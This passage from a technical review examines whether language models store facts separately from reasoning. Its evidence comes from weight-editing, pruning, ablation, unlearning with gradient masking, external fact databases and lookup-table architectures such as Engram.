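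These results only partly support the claim of separate directions. Memorised text and logic depended on the removed directions to very different degrees, but facts fell in between. Even memorised text differed from ordinary text only in how strongly it used each group of directions. At layer 22, the flattest half of the input directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to ordinary text, while the sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text. The directions used by the two kinds of text are therefore far from perpendicular.

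The results are weaker evidence about selective erasure, because the edit can't target a chosen list of facts and it left at least 74% of the closed-book scores in place. It also raised perplexity on general text from 19.0 to 22.8, so the model became somewhat worse at ordinary prediction.

### Testing the averaging argument with exact curvature

K-FAC is an approximation, so the pattern could in principle come from its errors. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) tested the argument in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, using models small enough to compute $F$ exactly for each layer. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs and 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels, which it could only learn by memorising.

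Keeping only the 45 or so sharpest directions in the first layer was enough for nearly full accuracy on photographs, but the classifier then gave the memorised label to fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, no number of directions separated accuracy on photographs from recall of the memorised labels. In small transformers trained on regression problems, keeping only the sharpest directions of a middle MLP layer made the model worse at problems it had memorised and better at new ones. The same edit to the adjacent attention layer only made the model worse.

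The result also depended on the data used to compute $F$. When Bernstein and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the photographs instead of adding noise images, the network as a whole showed a separation only if they computed $F$ from correctly labelled photographs. In the first layer, mislabelled photographs and correctly labelled ones contributed in the same proportion to sharp and flat directions, which the averaging argument doesn't predict.

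This could seriously limit the erasing of facts from language models, because the equivalent of a correctly labelled dataset would be text free of the facts to be removed, and ordinary text is full of facts. Bernstein and colleagues warn that the separation between layers may be quite different in larger models.

### Arithmetic breaks with the rest of reasoning

In OLMo-2, arithmetic was more fragile than facts, though it ought to belong with reasoning if facts and reasoning formed two groups. The score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. The score on a BBH task made up entirely of multi-step sums fell proportionally more, from 29.2% to 11.6%. On MMLU-Pro, the mathematics score dropped by a third, while the computer science score stayed at 26%.

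On one GSM8K problem, the edited model set up the solution correctly but got the addition wrong. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models wrote out the same steps, correctly getting 80 and 160 and setting up the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but the edited model gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Other answers changed more, so this example doesn't prove that calculation errors caused all of the loss on GSM8K.

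One good explanation for why arithmetic behaves like memorised text is that models partly memorise it. Nikankin and colleagues found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025) that models do arithmetic with a collection of narrow rules in individual MLP neurons. A neuron might respond when a number in the problem falls within a certain range, and many such rules together favour the right answer. Another good explanation is that models have a precise general method for addition but seldom need it. Kantamneni and Tegmark argued in 2025 that language models add numbers using a form of trigonometry. Merullo and colleagues accept that they can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

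A direction that text seldom uses looks flat on average, whether it stores a passage or carries out addition, so flatness alone doesn't show that a direction stores a fact.

This supports the concern that MEMIT, LAW and AlphaEdit, which tend to edit along rarely used directions, could damage arithmetic. It also fits the larger loss on GSM8K when MEMIT edits to OLMo-2 protected only Wikipedia text. The evidence is indirect because Merullo and colleagues changed different matrices in different layers.

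Research on arithmetic also provides evidence against the simple view that MLP layers store facts and attention layers reason. In 2023, Stolfo and colleagues traced arithmetic through GPT-J and other models. They found that attention carries the numbers to the final token, where later MLP layers produce the result. So the same type of layer supplies both the answer to a sum and facts such as the Space Needle's location in Seattle.

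In newer models, a single MLP matrix can be critical for reasoning. In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) stored one input matrix in the last layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B at very low precision and left the rest unchanged. Although the matrix holds only 0.7% of the weights, the model's average over three reasoning tests fell from 65.2% to 48.9%, and its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42.2% to 20.0%. They didn't test factual recall after this change, so the matrix may be just as important for facts.

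### Does recall fail first when weights are removed?

Pruning sets a share of a model's weights to zero, usually to reduce the memory and computation it needs. The algorithms remove the weights that least affect each layer's output on a small sample of text. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) used pruning to compare recall with in-context learning, the ability to work from information in the prompt. They pruned four models of 13 to 33 billion parameters and recorded what share of the weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

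| Task | Weights removed |
|---|---|
| Closed-book questions, TriviaQA | 30% |
| Closed-book questions, WebQuestions | 40% |
| Open-book questions, TriviaQA | 50% |
| Open-book questions, NaturalQuestions | 60% |
| Questions where the supplied text contradicts a known fact | 70% |
| Learning a linear rule from 32 examples | 60% |
| Learning a decision tree from 32 examples | 70% |

The questions with contradictory text are useful because a model that answers from memory gets them wrong. In the last two tasks, which involve more than copying, the prompt lists groups of four whole numbers, each with a label, and the model has to label a new group.

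Jin and colleagues found the same pattern in separately trained models of different sizes. Replacing a 30-billion-parameter model with a 13-billion one lowered accuracy on closed-book questions by more than 5%, while a 6.7-billion one was good enough for open-book questions. They suggest that the number of weights needed to store facts grows with the number of facts, whereas a small set of weights may be able to learn from any prompt.

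Pruning could damage factual recall more than other abilities even if they don't use separate directions in the weights. Suppose a matrix stores 1,000 facts and also copies words from the prompt, and both functions use every weight. Removing weights could spoil 300 of the facts while copying still works, because copying tolerates more error. Pruning is better evidence for selective erasure than for separate directions, since it shows that changing the weights can reduce recall while largely sparing some other abilities, although nobody chose which facts would be lost.

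Jin and colleagues also pruned the MLP and attention layers of LLaMA-13B separately. Removing 60% of the MLP weights lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights did. The two types of layer mattered about equally for learning a linear rule. Recalling facts therefore depends more on MLP layers than on attention layers, but the model also uses MLP layers for other tasks.

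Their tasks don't require long chains of reasoning, so a later test on a reasoning model is useful. Zhang, Kwek and colleagues pruned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B in stages and tested it on MuSiQue (multi-hop questions, asked closed-book), FOLIO (logic) and Temporal Sequences (working out when something could have happened).

| Weights removed | MuSiQue | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences |
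|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.0% | 63.3% | 78.8% | 100% |
| 30% | 14.0% | 63.3% | 79.3% | 99.6% |
| 40% | 6.0% | 56.7% | 73.9% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 26.7% | 70.9% | 97.2% |
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 65.0% | 95.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 49.8% | 15.6% |

Closed-book questions failed first, then competition mathematics, then logic and reasoning about time. The order was similar in the curvature study, except that mathematics suffered slightly more than facts there. But MuSiQue also requires the model to combine facts, and its scores were low from the start, so the early drop may not be purely a loss of recall. Each test was also run only once.

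*UniComp* (Von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. It reports that Llama-3.1-8B kept 84% of its knowledge score and 40% of its reasoning score after half its weights were removed with a method called Wanda. Its GSM8K score fell from 76.8% to 19.5%.

Much of this disagreement comes from the tests. The knowledge benchmarks are all multiple-choice, so guessing raises the scores. MMLU fell from 61.4% to 40.6%, which is two thirds of the original score but only 43% of the original score above guessing. The reasoning average consists mostly of mathematics that the model has to write out, where guessing hardly helps. GSM8K fell further, to 25% on the same basis, but the gap between 43% and 25% is much smaller than the one between 84% and 40%. The knowledge average also includes HellaSwag, which requires little factual recall.

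The sample text also made a large difference. When von Rad and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B with SparseGPT, the method Jin and colleagues had used, the model scored 36.9% on GSM8K with a sample from the web and 55% with a sample of mathematics and science questions. With the second sample, it still did well on the knowledge benchmarks. Which ability fails first therefore depends partly on which text the algorithm is meant to protect, as with MEMIT.

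### Disabling recall and reasoning separately

Recall might fail before reasoning just because it is more fragile. Fragility would be a harder explanation to defend if one intervention damaged recall and spared reasoning, while another did the reverse. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) report both effects in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*. They looked for layers, attention heads and MLP neurons that were more active on one type of question, then disabled them.

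| Components disabled in Qwen2.5-7B | Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Random components | −2% | −2% |

We would expect this kind of result if facts and reasoning were kept in different parts of the model, but the experiment was very small. It used 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions, so each of the larger effects amounts to only four or five questions. The two types of question also looked different. Recall questions were like "What is the capital of France?", while the reasoning set included puzzles that ask the model to work out the grammar of Chickasaw from a few translated sentences. So some of the "reasoning" components may just process unfamiliar words or long prompts.

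Fartale and colleagues also describe early layers as serving recall and late ones as serving reasoning, but the layers that passed their consistency check don't fit this description well. The reasoning layers were 1, 2 and 18, and the 15 recall layers included 19 and 25. The abstract says the pattern holds for Qwen, LLaMA-3 and Mistral, but the experiments cover only Qwen2.5-7B, and the conclusion lists LLaMA and Mistral as future work.

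Other evidence suggests such divisions vary between model families. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) grouped attention heads by their role in solving logic problems, such as fetching a fact or passing information on. In Qwen3, disabling the heads for one role did much more harm than disabling heads with no assigned role. In Llama 3.1, the roles did not separate cleanly, and Mistral deteriorated sharply whichever heads were disabled.

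A much larger comparison from November 2026 doesn't settle the question, because it involved no interventions. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang and colleagues scored 16 models on 24 benchmarks, but they examined internal activity in only one to three models, depending on the analysis. In one test, they trained a simple classifier to identify the correct option from a model's internal vector before the model started to answer. They compared the classifier's accuracy with that of always choosing the most common option.

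The classifier for Qwen2.5-7B beat the baseline by 22 and 69 percentage points on two knowledge benchmarks, and by 18 and 11 points on two reasoning benchmarks. The classifiers for Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3 hardly beat it on the reasoning benchmarks. So the two kinds of task produce different internal patterns. But this difference could appear even if the same weights handled both, because a classifier can't find an answer that the model hasn't worked out yet.

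Wang and colleagues make no causal claim. They also compared how many internal values in the lowest layers were close to zero on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. The difference was not statistically significant, and the measurement depended heavily on the last token of the prompt. Their results are compatible with knowledge and reasoning having separate locations but don't test whether they do.

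### Why finding a fact's location is so difficult

Claims about where a model stores a fact often rely on a method that finds where the fact seems to be and an edit there that changes it. Hase and colleagues showed that the results of such methods hardly help predict which edits will succeed, so successful edits are weak evidence that facts and reasoning are stored in different places. This finding doesn't count against selective erasure, which doesn't depend on knowing where the model stored a fact.

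In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu and colleagues criticised the idea of "knowledge neurons", individual MLP neurons thought to store particular facts. They applied the kinds of methods used to edit facts to grammar, such as the choice between "this" and "these" before a noun, and could change grammatical patterns through MLP weights in much the same way. They concluded that MLP weights store complex patterns that don't amount to knowledge, and that an account of factual recall also has to include attention. If they are right, editing "fact" neurons may also change general language patterns, which weakens the case that facts and reasoning are kept in separate places.

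*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) reports the same difficulty with single neurons. Researchers ranked neurons by how much information their activity carried about the answer, and again by how much damage disabling them did. The two rankings put the same neuron first in only one of five models. The paper also cites earlier evidence that several neurons can carry the same fact, so disabling any one of them changes little. An experimenter could then wrongly conclude that the disabled neuron has nothing to do with the fact.

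Where a model stores a fact may depend on the question. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) found that different sets of weights support the same fact in different tasks. During training, a model that had learned a fact for one task often failed to produce it in another. They also found that written reasoning helps partly because it uses weights beyond those tied to the task being tested.

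This makes it harder to define separate locations for facts and reasoning, because a fact may have several locations, and the model may use some of them only when it reasons. It also makes selective erasure harder to verify. LAW and MEMIT target facts through sentences for the model to complete, so the model could still use a washed fact in a different kind of task.

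## Can training make facts easier to remove without harming reasoning?

Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting text, whichever weights it uses, so nothing keeps facts separate from other abilities. The overlap that researchers find between them could therefore come from how developers train models rather than from a limit of the transformer. If so, training models differently, or giving them a separate place to store facts, should make facts easier to remove.

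### Six models with graded separation

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, trained six language models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. The models had the same design and data but differed in how strongly the training pushed them to separate knowledge of biology from everything else.

The technique, selective gradient masking, sets part of the gradient for a passage to zero, so training on that passage leaves the corresponding weights unchanged. Wybitul and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each of the 16 blocks for biology, which made up about 3.7% of the text. They then treated passages differently depending on their subject.

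| Text | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | On | Only the reserved ones |
| A random 10% of other text | Off | Only the others |
| The remaining 90% of other text | On | All |

What the model learns from biology passages therefore collects in the reserved weights. Under the second rule, the model trains on other subjects without those weights, so it doesn't come to depend on them.

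The group varied the degree of separation by masking during the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. To measure the separation, they compared the final-layer vectors for biology passages with those for other passages. Three measures of separation rose with the amount of masking, most sharply between 40% and 60%.

They then tried to erase biology from each model with three unlearning methods that used no information about the reserved weights. To compare the models fairly, they measured how much performance on other text had worsened when the prediction error on biology had risen by 0.4, which raises perplexity by about half.

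| Unlearning method | What it does | Damage in the most separated models, compared with the ordinary one |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Makes biology text less likely while training on other text | About 4 times less |
| Weight divergence | Moves the weights far from their original values while training on other text | About 1.3 times less |
| RMU | Scrambles internal vectors on biology text and holds them steady on other text | About 4 times less |

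The first result is the clearest. The three models with the most masking did much better than the three with the least, and damage also fell about fourfold on medicine, chemistry and earth science, even though the unlearning method included nothing to protect them. The weight-divergence result is weak because the error ranges overlap. RMU did about a hundred times less damage than weight divergence to begin with, so its fourfold reduction was tiny in absolute terms. Under RMU, the model with 20% masking also did about as well as the most separated ones.

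### What the experiment shows about cause

Earlier studies of entanglement kept the model fixed and changed either the data to be erased or the unlearning method. If one set of data was harder to erase, the reason could have been its entanglement with other knowledge or any other property of the data. Wybitul and colleagues kept the data and methods fixed and changed the model, so the difference in damage must come from how masking changed the model.

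Entanglement is the most likely explanation, though the researchers accept that masking may have changed other properties too. For example, masking also packs biology knowledge into a small number of weights, so an unlearning method might do less damage simply because it has fewer weights to change. They also tested only one model at each level of masking. And because they measured damage from each model's own starting point, the fourfold reduction in damage leaves out any loss in general performance caused by masking itself.

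The experiment separates one subject from another, not facts from reasoning. An article on evolution states facts about finches and also explains why a certain beak helps a bird survive a drought, and masking sends both to the reserved weights. The text to be retained is also full of facts, about history and geography. The experiment measures damage by prediction error on Wikipedia and includes no reasoning test. The results do show that training can change how much harm an erasure does, so the damage seen in one model is a poor guide to transformers in general.

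Using the same technique on facts and reasoning would require labelling the training text as one or the other, which is hard because a single sentence often contains both. Labelling individual words is more practical, and one family of models is trained in roughly this way.

### Keeping facts in an external database

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained models to look facts up in a database instead of memorising them. The approach now goes by the name of limited-memory language models. Before training, a separate model goes through the text and marks specific facts, such as Napoleon's date of birth. It stores each one in the database as a triple and inserts a lookup into the text at that point. The training objective then leaves out the positions $M$ that hold the returned facts:

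$$L = -\sum_{t \notin M} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is the text before it. Training rewards the model only for writing the right lookup and continuing sensibly from the answer, not for predicting the date from memory. When the trained model writes a lookup, software fetches the fact and inserts it into the text.

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the written query with one of the model's internal vectors and the triples with free text, which extends the method to facts that don't fit into triples.

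Switching off a store like this tests whether facts and reasoning are separate more directly than editing an ordinary model does. Every other weight stays the same, so any damage can't come from a badly made edit, and the experimenters know exactly what they removed. The table compares the largest model from each group with an ordinary model of the same size and training data.

| Model and test | Ordinary model | Database on | Database off |
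|---|---|---|---|
| 382 million parameters, factual statements (T-REx) | 52.0% | 58.1% | 38.5% |
| 382 million, accuracy of written biographies | 14.0% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| 360 million, factual statements (T-REx) | 50.5% | 54.5% | 33.3% |
| 360 million, TriviaQA | 18.6% | 36.9% | 9.2% |
| 360 million, PopQA (questions about obscure subjects) | 18.9% | 50.6% | 17.3% |

Much, but not all, of the factual knowledge was outside the weights. Without its database, each model could still complete at least a third of the factual statements. Some of those answers may be guesses, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights. On PopQA, the model without its database did almost as well as the ordinary one, probably because an ordinary model of this size knows so few obscure facts that there was little to keep out of the weights.

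Both groups found that their models matched ordinary ones on tests of language understanding. So a model can learn to handle language about as well without being rewarded for memorising the marked facts. But these models are too small to test whether multi-step reasoning would develop equally well. Even GPT2-XL, which is much larger, could barely solve any GSM8K problems. Zhao and colleagues leave complex reasoning as an open challenge.

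Feldman and colleagues also enlarged the database from 240 million entries to 2.2 billion. Their model became substantially better at predicting general web text, but slightly worse on a simplified version of Wikipedia whose facts the smaller database already covered. They didn't test how the larger database affects reasoning.

### Deleting entries from the database

Erasing a fact from such a model means deleting a database entry, without changing any weights. Zhao and colleagues deleted the entries for a set of invented authors from the TOFU benchmark, and the model forgot them without doing worse on the benchmark's other questions.

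Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, checked whether a model could still recover facts deleted from its database. They ran 12,228 tests on Zhao and colleagues' original database and twelve of their own, asking about each deleted fact with lookups on and off. With lookups off, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time. With lookups on, it recovered 0.7% of the answers from the original database and 13.6% from databases in which they had planted related entries. After they deleted the capital of the United States, for example, the model could still get the answer from an entry giving Washington as the seat of government. An administrator who deletes a fact from the database faces the same problem as someone who erases one from the weights, because the model can recover it from related facts.

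The figure of 0.11% seems inconsistent with a model that completes 38.5% of factual statements without its database. The audit used different questions and required an exact match, which explains part of the gap. A model trained to look answers up may also produce nothing useful when it can't, even if its weights hold the fact. In that case, the audit underestimates how much factual knowledge the weights hold.

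### Lookup tables inside the model

Other designs keep the store inside the network, where training fills it automatically. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, replaced up to three of a transformer's MLP layers with a table of trainable keys and values. For each token, the model compares a query vector $q$ with the keys, picks the few that match best, and returns a weighted sum of their values:

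$$y = \sum_{i \in I} s_i v_i, \qquad s = \text{softmax}(K_I\, q)$$

$I$ is the set of selected entries, and the softmax turns their match scores into weights that add up to 1. This design explicitly implements the lookup table that an MLP layer can be interpreted as, except that only a handful of entries respond to each token.

Berges and colleagues compared a plain model of 1.3 billion parameters with one that had a lookup table of 64 million entries. The score on TriviaQA rose from 32.6 to 62.1, but accuracy on a test of physical common sense rose only from 72.7% to 77.3%. The score on the multi-hop questions in HotpotQA rose from 13.9 to 20.5, which could come entirely from knowing more of the relevant facts. At 8 billion parameters, the model with a table scored two points higher on one programming test and two points lower on another. The extra memory mostly improved factual knowledge.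 Replacing more than three MLP layers with tables made the models worse, so those layers evidently do something that a lookup table can't. The group didn't test a model with its table switched off.

DeepSeek's version, Engram, doesn't need a search. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, use the last two or three tokens of the text to calculate row numbers in a very large table. At the end of "Princess of Wales", the model fetches whatever training has stored for those words. Since the same words can mean different things in different places, a gate then decides how much of the fetched vector to let through:

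$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{h \cdot k}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

The vector $h$ is the model's current vector at that token, and $k$ is a key computed from the fetched rows. Both are rescaled to a standard size, and $d$ is the number of entries in each. The function $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. If the fetched material doesn't fit the context, $\alpha$ is close to 0 and the material has almost no effect.

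Engram is already used at large scale. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters in its Engram tables, and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a similar gated lookup from another developer.

### A larger store also improved reasoning

Cheng and colleagues compared three models that do the same amount of computation per token. The first is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many parallel MLP layers in each block and uses only a few of them for any token. The second has the same total size, but 5.7 billion of its parameters are in an Engram table instead of experts. The third has a larger table, with 18.5 billion parameters.

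| Test | No table | 5.7 billion | 18.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| PopQA | 19.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
| MMLU | 57.4% | 60.4% | 60.6% |
| BBH | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
| GSM8K | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.6% |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 37.8% | 40.8% | 38.4% |

BBH scores improved more than scores on either trivia test. If facts and reasoning drew on entirely separate resources, a bigger store of facts would not affect reasoning. Some BBH tasks involve films or sports, so better recall may account for part of the gain, but that explanation doesn't work well for the arithmetic problems in GSM8K.

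Cheng and colleagues argue that an ordinary model spends its early layers assembling names and stock phrases, and that the table frees those layers for other work. They found that the vectors at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without a table. If they are right, facts and reasoning use the same layers in an ordinary model, and a separate store for facts leaves more of those layers for reasoning. In smaller models of fixed size, however, enlarging the table helped only up to a point, and prediction was best when the table received about 20–25% of the parameters that a token doesn't use.

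### Switching the tables off

When Cheng and colleagues suppressed the table's output, the model kept only 29–44% of its scores on factual tests but 81–93% of its scores on reading comprehension. The gap is larger than in most experiments on ordinary models, and it fits the idea that a transformer can keep much of its recall and its ability to use a supplied text in different places.

In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did the same to two much larger models by setting every row of the models' tables to zero.

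| Test | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Tables off | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Tables off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 52.4% | 15.6% | 39.6% | 26.7% |
| TriviaQA | 82.8% | 68.4% | 75.4% | 65.7% |
| NaturalQuestions | 32.7% | 23.4% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| CMMLU (exam questions in Chinese) | 89.5% | 81.4% | 88.8% | 84.3% |

DeepSeek's model still wrote well-formed answers, but they were often wrong. It lost over two thirds of its score on obscure subjects and only about a sixth on TriviaQA, so most of the better-known facts must also be in the main weights. The gate's behavior fits this pattern. In a question about the novel *The Pianoplayers*, it was nearly closed at "The" and most open on the tokens of "Pianoplayers". Training didn't require these models to put every fact in the table, and they seem to use it for facts that the rest of the network would have difficulty storing.

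This makes the tables a poor tool for erasing a chosen fact. Deleting the rows for a person's name would remove everything those rows store about that person, not just the chosen fact, and could also affect other phrases that share the rows. A well-known fact would probably survive in the main weights anyway. An external database is much easier to edit, but so far only very small models have one.

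The tests also leave out reasoning. Chen and colleagues measured only knowledge. Cheng and colleagues concentrated on recall and reading because their model had never run without its table during training, and they warn that suddenly removing it may add noise to tasks that mix several abilities. A drop in mathematics would therefore be ambiguous. It could mean that the model needs something in the table, or only that the sudden change disrupted the model.

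Selective gradient masking suggests a remedy because it switches off the reserved weights for a tenth of the other text during training. A developer could likewise switch off an Engram table while training on passages that supply their own facts, then test the finished model without the table on multi-step problems that also supply the necessary facts. If the model still solved them, that would be much stronger evidence than a good reading score that its reasoning is separate from its stored facts.
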